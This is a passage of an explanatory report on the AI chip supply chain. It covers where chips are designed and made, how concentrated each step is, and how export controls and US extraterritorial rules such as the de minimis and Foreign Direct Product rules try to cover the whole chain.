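# Cross-border policy coverage of the AI hardware supply chain

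## The countries an AI chip passes through

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models in data centres. It performs very large numbers of simple calculations at once, far faster than ordinary processors can. Building a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million by the end of 2025, and most big AI companies still said they wanted more than they could buy.

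American firms do most AI chip design and a Taiwanese firm does most of the manufacturing, with machines, memory and materials from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, China and the United States. In *AI Supply Chains*, the historian Miller (2026) concludes that no country, including the United States and China, is close to self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A government that wants to influence who obtains AI chips, or how companies make them, therefore has only some of the steps on its own territory.

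### Design, materials and machines

The route of Nvidia's Blackwell processor, released in 2024, for example, starts in California, where Nvidia has its headquarters. Engineers work out how to arrange billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. They use electronic design automation software, which converts a description of what the circuit should do into a physical layout and checks it for errors. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group, sell most of this software. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so like Google, Amazon and AMD, it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

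The foundry prints chips on wafers, polished silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Smelters, most of them in China, turn quartz into silicon metal. Other plants purify the silicon, grow it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. The two largest wafer makers, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese, and the next largest are GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. Japanese companies also lead in photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats a wafer before each round of printing. The main suppliers include JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu.

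Some chip inputs are important even though they cost almost nothing. Chip factories use helium as an inert gas, and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Qatar, which produces 34 percent of the world's supply, had to halt production in 2026 because of the war in Iran. China produces nearly all the world's primary gallium, a metal that chips need in small amounts, and has already restricted its export. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which the economist Akimitsu measures concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain, explains why the price of such a material is a poor guide to its importance. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only a tenth of a percent to that cost, but running out of gallium would stop production.

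Inside the factory, machines build the circuit layer by layer. One deposits a thin film on the wafer, another projects a pattern of light onto the photoresist, another etches away material along the pattern, and others inspect the result. Then the cycle repeats. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts the total at about 5,000 steps. Five companies sell most of the machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and ASML of the Netherlands.

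Lithography, which projects the pattern onto the wafer, limits how small a chip's features can be. Machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light can print most layers, and ASML competes with Japan's Nikon and Canon to sell them. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength, and only ASML makes EUV machines.

### Fabrication, memory and assembly

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes Blackwell on a process from its 4-nanometre family. Such names once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but now they label generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whichever company designed them, and most are made in Taiwan. Since October 2025, some Blackwell wafers have come from its plant near Phoenix, Arizona. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American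 chip supply chain prowess* follows this change through the later steps of production.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it and supply data fast enough to keep up with it. SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM in South Korea, and Micron, an American company, makes it in Taiwan and Japan. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production at the end of 2025.

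Advanced packaging joins the parts. For Blackwell, TSMC mounts two large processor dies (the pieces cut from the wafer) and eight stacks of HBM on a layer of silicon whose wiring connects them, then attaches the assembly to a base that usually comes from Japan or Taiwan. TSMC calls this method CoWoS, and all its CoWoS plants are in Taiwan, so a die made at the Phoenix plant travels roughly 7,000 miles across the Pacific to be packaged. Ordinary packaging and testing are concentrated in the same region. Taiwanese and Chinese companies have over 70 percent of the world market for outsourced packaging and testing, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC.

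Contract manufacturers then mount the finished processors on boards, add cooling and network connections, and install the boards in racks. Two of the largest are the Taiwanese companies Foxconn and Wistron. Foxconn is building a factory in Houston to make parts of Nvidia's systems, and Wistron has a new site in Fort Worth. Both sites will use processors from Taiwan. At the data centre, the operator connects the racks to power, cooling and one another. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven.

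### How concentrated each step is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of everyone in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each *s* is one participant's share in percent. A market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000, while a market split evenly among a hundred firms scores 100. Squaring makes a big firm count for much more than several small ones with the same combined share. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

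TSMC has about 90 percent of advanced packaging, which gives an index of 90², or 8,100. The other 10 percent would add only 100 points if a single rival held all of it, and 10 if ten rivals held 1 percent each. Akimitsu leaves such remainders out, so 8,100 is a lower bound. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 for packaging.

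TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 percent of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9 percent, SMIC of China 5.4, UMC of Taiwan 3.9 and GlobalFoundries of the United States 3.2. In the same calculation for foundries, the squares of these shares add up to about 5,350, and TSMC accounts for all but 90 points. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share at 75 percent in the third quarter, as reported in News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026).

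In the table, the foundry row uses TrendForce's shares. The other rows come from Akimitsu, who mostly used market figures for 2025.

| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon metal | China, 87% | 7,590 |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Silicon wafers | five firms, 90% | not available |
| Design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| AI chips, by designer | one firm, 86% | not available |
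| Chipmaking equipment | five firms, 70% | not available |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Contract fabrication, all chips | TSMC, 72.5% | about 5,350 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud infrastructure | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

The rows for silicon metal and gallium treat each country as one participant, while the others count firms, so comparing the two kinds requires care. Memory, for example, is more concentrated when counted by country. Its index of 4,174 and the leader's 57 percent share imply that the other two suppliers hold about 22 and 21 percent. SK Hynix and Samsung are both Korean, so Korean companies hold nearly four fifths of the market.

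The 86 percent figure for Nvidia's share of AI chips is higher than Epoch AI's estimates of about half of the units sold and over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Epoch AI's estimates are probably lower because they include the chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres, whereas market analysts tend to count only what companies sell to one another.

### Taiwan's share of advanced fabrication

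For years, writers have credited Taiwan with 92 percent of the world's production of leading-edge logic chips, which calculate rather than store data. Akimitsu repeats the figure in 2026, but its source dates from 2021. The United States made almost none of these chips at that time. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* puts the American share of capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres at zero in 2022.

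TSMC's first Arizona factory has since gone into production, and the company is raising its capacity by a factor of 1.8 in 2026. The best recent figure that accounts for this factory comes from the Stimson Center, which reported in May 2026 that about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips are still physically made in Taiwan, with one of six planned Arizona factories running. The Stimson Center does not explain how it arrived at the number, but TSMC's output makes it plausible. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million 300-millimetre wafers in 2025, or 1.25 million a month. It describes the Arizona site's output as tens of thousands of wafers a month, and every ten thousand is 0.8 percent of the company's total. The research firm SemiAnalysis likewise places over 90 percent of TSMC's capacity in Taiwan. Both comparisons include older technology, but Arizona makes only advanced chips,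 so its share of advanced output must be somewhat larger than they suggest.

Figures for advanced chipmaking also depend on how "advanced" is defined. TSMC (2026) counts processes of 7 nanometres and below, which brought in 77 percent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) used a looser definition that included 16- and 14-nanometre processes, and gave Taiwan only 66 percent of advanced foundry capacity, ahead of South Korea with 11 percent, the United States with 10 and China with 9.

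Counting only the newest generation of chips also lowers Taiwan's share. Intel and Samsung were both selling 2-nanometre-class products in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Intel's newest Arizona factory could process around 40,000 wafers of this class a month at full capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC, whose 2-nanometre production is all in Taiwan for now, will reach about 90,000 a month by the end of the year. On those numbers, Taiwan's share of the newest generation would be far below 90 percent. But Intel's factory makes processors for personal computers and servers, and Miller and Epoch AI agree that nearly all manufacturing of AI chips runs through Taiwan.

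*Taiwan chipmaker TSMC to invest another $100bn in Arizona fabs* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports TSMC's latest expansion abroad. Taiwan's economy ministry nevertheless expects the island to have about 85 percent of production below 5 nanometres in 2030, according to TrendForce (2026).

### Where the computing power and the developers are

Most buyers of this manufacturing are in the United States. Companies headquartered there made $425 billion of the world's $795.6 billion in chip sales in 2025, or 53.4 percent, according to IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026). Much of that money came from chips that TSMC had manufactured. A TSMC executive said in May 2026 that the company had helped its customers, most of them American, earn more than $350 billion in revenue the year before, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Four of the five largest AI chip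 designers are American. The fifth, China's Huawei, accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025 and relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

Computing power is harder to locate. Akimitsu uses cloud revenue as a proxy for installed capacity, and by that measure Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63 percent of the world market. All three are American, but many of their data centres are abroad. The Stimson Center counts more than 4,000 data centres of all kinds in the United States and describes American computing capacity as far greater than Taiwan's.

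Epoch AI's central estimate is that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China computing power equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. That is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country, which implies a rough total of 2 million H100 equivalents. This total is very uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for the smuggled part alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

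The developers of leading models are concentrated in the same two countries, China and the United States. Akimitsu, using Epoch AI's data, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, which together make up 90 percent of the total. The rest of the world, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, released 17. The concentration index for that year is about 4,000 when calculated by country and about 490 when calculated by developer. Counting releases gives every model the same weight, so it doesn't measure which country's models are better or more widely used. It is a good enough guide to where the customers for AI chips are, and most of them are outside Taiwan, which makes about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips.

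### Export licences

Governments mostly regulate the movement of these goods through export licences, which permit a particular exporter to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods don't need a licence, but a government keeps a list of controlled items, described by their technical characteristics, and a company must apply for a licence before exporting anything on the list. The application names the buyer and the intended use, and officials can approve it, approve it with conditions, or refuse it.

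The government of the country that goods are leaving normally grants the export licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences for AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government decides on ASML's machines, and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry decides on Tokyo Electron's. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, under rules that it has tightened and loosened several times.

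A single processor can pass through several of these jurisdictions before it is used. When TSMC sends a Blackwell die from Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging, the shipment is an export from the United States. The finished processor is then exported from Taiwan when it goes back to a server factory in Texas. Whether either shipment needs a licence depends on the exporting government's control list, the destination and the recipient.

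## Why one country's rules leave gaps

A government that refuses an export licence stops one sale. It usually wants more than that: for a particular buyer to go without the chips, or without the machines to make them. Whether the refusal achieves this depends on what the buyer does next, and much of that happens in other countries. The coverage of a rule is the set of steps, places and actors in the supply chain that it binds in practice. The case for extending coverage across borders runs as follows:

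1. Making and using AI chips takes many steps, and no country has all of them on its territory.
2. A government can enforce its rules mainly against people, companies and goods on its own territory.
3. Buyers who cannot get something in one place look for a substitute: another supplier, another route, or another company to buy or rent through.
4. The purpose of the rule is an outcome, such as keeping computing power from a foreign army or reducing pollution from chip factories, and not just a change in what domestic companies do.
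5. So where a substitute exists abroad, the rule will fall short unless it also binds whoever controls that substitute. That takes either the cooperation of other governments or a law that reaches into their territory.

Most of the disagreement is about how often a substitute exists, how good it is, and how quickly a new one can appear.

The argument for coordinating export controls with allies is much older than AI. The Export Control Act of 1949 let the US president restrict trade with communist countries unilaterally. But American officials recognised that these controls would not work on goods that other countries sold freely, according to a history by the consultancy International Business-Government Counsellors. A 1951 law therefore authorised controls shared with allies and threatened to cut off aid to countries that did not cooperate. The policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Title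 50—War and National Defense*, which governs American export controls today, describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind, and unilateral controls as generally less effective when an item is widely available abroad. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) applies this to AI, arguing that the United States cannot slow China's progress much without the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment.

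### What a national rule misses

When one country forbids its suppliers to make certain sales, the simplest substitute is a supplier in another country. Replacing the forbidden sales in this way is called backfilling. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) estimates that exports of chipmaking equipment from other producing countries rose by 66 percent on average after the United States restricted sales to China.

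Controlled chips can be diverted through third countries, meaning that they reach a user or country that their licence or the law does not allow. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports allegations that smugglers have used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets for China. Once a chip is in a third country, the government that licensed its export depends largely on local officials to find out where it goes next.

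China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion, while Chinese buyers obtained American tools through Southeast Asia, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. American toolmakers have factories in the region and can lawfully ship many of their products from there, so trade figures alone cannot show how much of this trade is illegal.

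Rules that name particular companies have a further weakness, because a company can act through others. The US Entity List, for example, names organisations to which exports need a licence that officials usually refuse. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House official who favours stricter controls, describes how sellers could act through subsidiaries. Overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers could sell certain equipment to some Chinese factories on the list without a licence, but their parent companies could not. The United States narrowed this gap in December 2024.

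Buyers can do something similar. McGuire lists Huawei-affiliated factories that are not on the Entity List, some of them across the street from factories that are. A Chinese company can also buy through a subsidiary in another country. Park notes that the US Commerce Department issued guidance in May 2026 to clarify when exports of advanced computing products to such subsidiaries need a licence.

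A developer can also rent computing power from a data centre in another country, sending data across the border without owning or moving any chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that controls on chip exports do not by themselves provide any way to prevent this. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, but a customer turned away by one company can split the work among several others, including companies in countries that require no checks.

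Some rules concern how chips are made rather than who gets them. A country that imports chips may object to the way a factory abroad disposes of its chemicals, but it has no inspectors there. If it sets strict standards only for its own factories, companies can move the dirtiest steps elsewhere. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) describes a workshop in which experts on the semiconductor industry proposed environmental measures, greater transparency and memoranda of collaboration between the countries in the chain. These problems call for rules that apply where the harm occurs. A government's control over a scarce machine helps only if that government is willing to make clean production a condition of sale.

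### Steps in series, suppliers in parallel

Every AI chip needs a design, a wafer, a processor die, memory and packaging. These steps are in series: all of them have to happen, so the scarcest one limits the number of finished chips. Within a step, several suppliers may offer the same thing. They are in parallel, and a buyer can add together what each is willing to sell. Let *S* be the total that the willing suppliers at a step can provide, measured by the number of chips it would support. The output of the chain is then

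Q = min(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ)

If any one *S* falls to zero, so does *Q*, so a government doesn't have to control every step. But each *S* is a sum over suppliers, and it falls to zero only when every supplier at that step stops selling. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that controlling them controls the step. As Akimitsu puts it, controlling an input that nobody else can supply amounts to controlling the output that requires it.

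In this example, which uses invented numbers, a buyer needs 100 machines a year. Country A can supply 60, country B 40 and country C 30, and the machines are interchangeable.

| Countries that restrict sales | Machines still available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 0 |
| A | 70 | 30 |
| B | 90 | 10 |
| C | 100 | 0 |
| A and B | 30 | 70 |
| A and C | 40 | 60 |
| B and C | 60 | 40 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 100 |

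If C acts alone, the buyer loses nothing, because A and B can still supply exactly 100 machines. If A, the largest supplier, acts alone, the buyer still gets 70. Even if A and B act together, the buyer still gets 30.

This example may also help explain why a coalition is hard to hold together. Suppose A had been selling its full 60 machines, and B and C the other 40 between them. When A stops, B and C can sell 70. A loses 60 sales, but the buyer loses only 30 machines because A's competitors supply the other 30. If B then joins A, C becomes the only seller and can raise its price. C can also expand. If it adds capacity for ten more machines each year, it will meet the buyer's whole need after seven years, and the restriction by A and B will only have delayed the buyer.

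If one country makes all the machines, its restriction leaves the buyer with none, whatever other governments do. EUV lithography comes closest to this case, because ASML has no competitor.

US regulations include a similar calculation in the test BIS uses to assess the "foreign availability" of a controlled item. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the item must be available in fact from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and of comparable quality. If the United States were country C in the example, the other two countries could supply enough to defeat its control, but they could not if it were country A. Quality can change the result. If only A's machines could make advanced chips, A would be the sole supplier for that purpose, and the 70 machines from elsewhere would not matter.

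A factory needs machines for lithography, etching, deposition and inspection, and a company that sells one kind may not sell another. Each kind is therefore a separate step in the model with its own competitors, and the five big toolmakers can't be counted as five parallel suppliers. The formula also leaves out stockpiles. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) mention reports that China was amassing equipment and materials ahead of expected controls. Those stockpiles would keep factories running for a while after *S* had fallen to zero.

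Many policies don't need wide coverage. A country can regulate waste water from its own factories without other countries' agreement. A government that wants a two-year delay can ignore a substitute that will take five years to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic oversight of AI training, without rules on chips, because the situation is not very adversarial. Between rival states, secret data centres become a concern, and the paper describes tracking chips from the factory onwards as preferable.

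### Concentration as a governance asset

When researchers in AI governance study the supply chain, they ask more broadly which of the things that go into an AI system a government can oversee. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave what became the standard answer. They compared computing power with data, algorithms and finished models on four properties: how easily an outsider can notice each one (detectability), how easily someone can deny others its use (excludability), how easily someone can measure it (quantifiability), and how few suppliers it has.

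| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | high | low | low | low |
| Excludability | high | medium | low | medium |
| Quantifiability | high | medium | medium | low |
| Supply concentration | high | low | medium | high |

The ratings are the group's own judgements, but the reasoning is straightforward. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm can make another for almost nothing, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one customer can use fully at a time. The data centres that train leading models use so much power that they are hard to hide, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 of the largest class existed in 2023. They argue that governments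 could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules.

Later work compares chips with nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers jointly control, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. Belfield also argues that if a few countries control the supply of advanced chips, they can encourage other states to accept common safety rules by offering access to any that do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that an international monitor would need to watch fewer than 20 factories.

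According to two papers from 2026, the time to close these gaps is limited. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of overseeing AI through its hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. These include tamper-resistant counters that record how much calculation a chip has done. Earlier estimates that Ansari cites give 18 months to four years to develop the counters and another four years to get them into enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. If advanced fabrication spreads in the meantime to countries that will not require the counters, the opportunity to oversee AI this way will have passed.

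*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Barnett wants governments to remain able to halt AI development if they come to think it too dangerous. On this view, they should let chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to accept international verification later. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips from a few factories than to find chips already sold.

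The effect of spreading factories across countries depends on who owns them and where they are. TSMC's Arizona plants have brought advanced fabrication to another country. Because TSMC owns them, a monitor who already works with the company only has a few more sites to visit, though Taiwan's government no longer decides alone what may leave TSMC's factories. An advanced Chinese foundry using Chinese-made machines would be a much bigger change, because it would add a supplier that neither TSMC nor any allied government could influence.

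### Whether the concentration will last

A policy that relies on concentrated supply is vulnerable because the supply may not stay concentrated. China has invested heavily in its own chip industry to reduce that concentration. Chinese toolmakers held 14 percent of their home market in 2023, and McGuire reports that their share had more than doubled since 2020.

The usual reply is that China will take a long time to catch up. According to McGuire, a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. ASML's chief executive has estimated that China is 10 to 15 years behind the company's best machines. If these estimates are right, there is time to develop and install the counters that Ansari describes, but less than the estimates suggest, because China does not need to match ASML to make a useful number of AI chips.

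The supply chain's concentration could also become less useful to policymakers even if it lasts. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. Ansari notes that developers have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, which weakens the assumption that training needs one large, visible site. Chatham House cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a developer that made up for limited hardware with better methods.

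Better methods are a serious problem for any plan to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's reach. They are a less serious problem for a government that wants to stay ahead, since they also help whoever has the most chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources.

A related objection is that export controls bring about the self-reliance they are meant to prevent. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes that the controls of 2022 and 2023 spurred China's government and industry into action. It finds that Chinese buyers' switch to domestic chips is most visible in older and commodity types. The controls on chip sales did not target those types, so the buyers were probably guarding against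 future restrictions or responding to subsidies.

Defenders of the controls answer that China had already decided to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* shows that reducing dependence on foreign chips and equipment was official Chinese policy before the American restrictions of April 2018. An essay in American Affairs disputes the broader claim that China always pursued self-reliance aggressively, and argues that semiconductors differed from other sectors because the tools were so complex and the supply chains so global. Both can be true, since a government may announce a policy of self-reliance while its chipmakers keep buying the best foreign machines for as long as they can.

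McGuire reports that China's most advanced logic chips were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind in 2025. This is evidence against the idea that controls had backfired by then, but it cannot show what would have happened without them or what the extra investment in China will produce later.

CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues against further unilateral American controls on equipment, partly because toolmakers in third countries have used the existing ones to win Chinese customers. Joint controls would prevent that, but they would also leave Chinese factories with no foreign supplier and so with a stronger reason to develop domestic ones. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues with a similar trade-off, in which very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation and very loose ones allow persistent evasion.

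### One chokepoint or many

The series model seems to be an argument against whole-chain policy. If stopping one step stops everything after it, governments could block EUV machines and leave the rest of the chain alone. McGuire says the Netherlands, at the United States' urging, has kept these machines out of China since 2019, and that as of November 2025 China still could not make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale.

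However, China makes 7-nanometre chips, including some AI chips, with the older DUV machines. EUV lithography is therefore a chokepoint for the newest chips but not for every useful one. Cutting off DUV machines as well would not require a large coalition, because only Dutch and Japanese companies make the machines that China needs for advanced chips. The objection is therefore largely right about production, since two governments at one step could do more than many governments at less critical steps.

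Controls on production do not affect chips that foreign factories have already made. Restricting lithography would not have kept out the smuggled chips that, by Epoch AI's estimate, provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and it would not affect rented computing. A chokepoint is also strongest at first. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) observes that restrictions impose immediate costs because companies cannot quickly qualify new suppliers and processes, but that this kind of power changes over time.

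Chatham House predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented", but the record on EUV machines does not so far support such a broad claim. Even so, it sensibly recommends combining export controls with limits on the computing power used for training, checks on cloud customers and restrictions on how people can use the most capable models, so that someone who gets around one measure still faces the others.

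### Power over other countries

The remaining objection is political, because rules that cover the whole chain would give the few states that control its chokepoints a say over everyone else's access to computing power. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of their own proposals, and warn that companies may try to capture the regulators. Ansari expects importing countries to resist any system that would let foreign governments disable their chips remotely, and cites research on countries with too little computing power of their own to influence AI much through such rules. Even close allies have reason to worry, because the United States withdrew a worldwide rule on chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed its limits on some advanced Nvidia chips. Chatham House advises friendly governments to be careful about relying on technology they do not control.

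One reply is to limit what the rules cover. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing, review the list of controlled technology periodically and build in procedural safeguards. Another is to share authority among governments. Ansari describes a proposal under which certain uses of AI chips would need approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments. Requiring approval from all would give each government a veto, which majority approval would not. Belfield would give states that accept oversight a share of the benefits as well as access to chips, modeled on the international system for nuclear energy.

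These replies are weaker than those to the other objections. Limits on scope protect small users, but they don't help a country that wants to train large models. Majority approval would help more, but Ansari finds that nobody has put a detailed design into practice, and the states that would have to give up some of their power now benefit from it. Proposals for the supply chain also conflict directly. Barnett wants to keep chip production in a few places so that governments can monitor it, while Chatham House wants like-minded countries to spread out their digital infrastructure so that no single actor controls every layer. Governments could partly reconcile these aims by keeping the factories few and spreading out the data centres, but importing countries would still depend on the states that host the factories.

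## How US law reaches goods made abroad

A government that cannot persuade other countries to adopt its export rules can try to apply them on those countries' territory. Lawyers call such rules extraterritorial. The most important ones for the AI supply chain are in the US Export Administration Regulations, which cover exports from the United States and also many goods that foreign companies make in their own countries and sell to each other.

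According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a product can come under these regulations if it is in the United States, is of US origin, or contains more controlled American parts than the de minimis rule allows. It can also come under them through the Foreign Direct Product Rule if American technology, software or equipment helped to make it. A separate rule covers the activities of American people and companies, whatever goods they are working with.

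A product that meets one of these tests is "subject to" US export law, which means BIS has authority over it, but the seller may not need a licence. This distinction matters most for allied countries, because some of their machines are subject to US law but can go to China without a US licence.

### US origin and the de minimis rule

Goods of US origin stay under US export law wherever they are. If a Korean chipmaker buys an American etching machine and later sells it to a factory in China, the sale is a "reexport", and it can need a US licence just as a shipment from California can.

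Companies sometimes dispute what counts as American. Applied Materials argued that some of its ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, were foreign goods because so many of the labour hours spent on them were worked abroad. BIS disagreed and penalised the company. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS considered the machines' content rather than the process of making them, so assembling American parts abroad does not by itself make a product foreign.

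When a product really is foreign but has American parts inside it, the de minimis rule applies. The exporter calculates

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product

BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content as American items that need a licence for the country where the finished product is going. The same machine can therefore have a different share of controlled content for each destination. If the United States adds one of the machine's parts to the control list, that share can rise even though the machine hasn't changed.

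Suppose a European company assembles a chipmaking machine and sells it for €10 million. The machine contains €3.5 million of American parts, but €1.5 million of them could go to China without a licence and so don't count. The controlled content is therefore €2 million, or 20 percent of the price. The threshold for most countries, including China, is 25 percent, so US law wouldn't apply to a sale there. For a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the threshold is 10 percent, so it would apply.

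Some goods have no threshold. In December 2024 BIS removed the threshold for certain advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024) describes. US law applies to this equipment if it contains even one US-origin chip of a type on the control list. If the European machine is equipment of this kind and one of its American parts is a €50 control chip, US law now applies to the machine, even if the manufacturer replaces every other American part.

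The zero threshold does not apply to some lithography machines used to make advanced chips if the exporting country has put them on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so these allies' own controls apply in place of American jurisdiction under this provision.

### The Foreign Direct Product Rule

A processor die designed with American software and made in Taiwan with American machines may contain no American parts. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers goods like this. It is a family of rules, 11 as of October 2026 according to the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL (2026). Each rule applies only to items that meet both a product test and a test of destination, buyer or use.

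Under the product test, an item must either be the "direct product" (the immediate result) of particular US technology or software, or come from a factory in which a "major component" is itself a direct product of US technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. It need not be made in the United States, so a machine that an American company builds in Malaysia to an American design can count.

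Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. The analysis goes like this:

1. The chip is not in the United States, and the foundry did not make it there, so it is not of US origin.
2. It contains no controlled American parts, so the de minimis rule leaves it outside US law.
3. The foundry used an etching machine that Lam Research designed with technology on the US control list. Etching is essential to making chips, so the machine is a major component, and the chip has the necessary link to American technology.
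4. The chip is powerful enough to be on the US control list for AI chips, which completes the product test in the version of the rule for advanced computing.
5. That version applies to chips going anywhere in the world. The chip is therefore subject to US law.
6. The foundry needs a US licence to send it to the Chinese designer. It would generally not need one to send a similar chip to a German company with no Chinese parent.

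An order for a simple internet router chip would not meet the condition in step 4, so the foundry could sell the chip to most Chinese companies without a US licence. It would still need a licence to sell the chip to Huawei, because the version of the rule written for Huawei has no list of controlled end products.

Almost any modern chip would pass step 3. BIS reviewed supply-chain data and concluded in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters should presume every chip was made with at least one. The rule would therefore lose much of its reach if foundries could manage without equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

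### The rule on US persons

US export law has long restricted what "US persons" may do anywhere in the world to help foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. In October 2022 BIS extended the restrictions to support for making certain advanced chips in China. An American engineer could now need a licence to install or repair a machine in a Shanghai factory, even if the machine had no American parts or technology.

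ASML responded within days by telling its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later BIS exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or in many allied countries. Even without that exemption, a foreign toolmaker could have sent non-American engineers, so the rule is most useful where American expertise is hard to replace.

### From Huawei to the equipment industry

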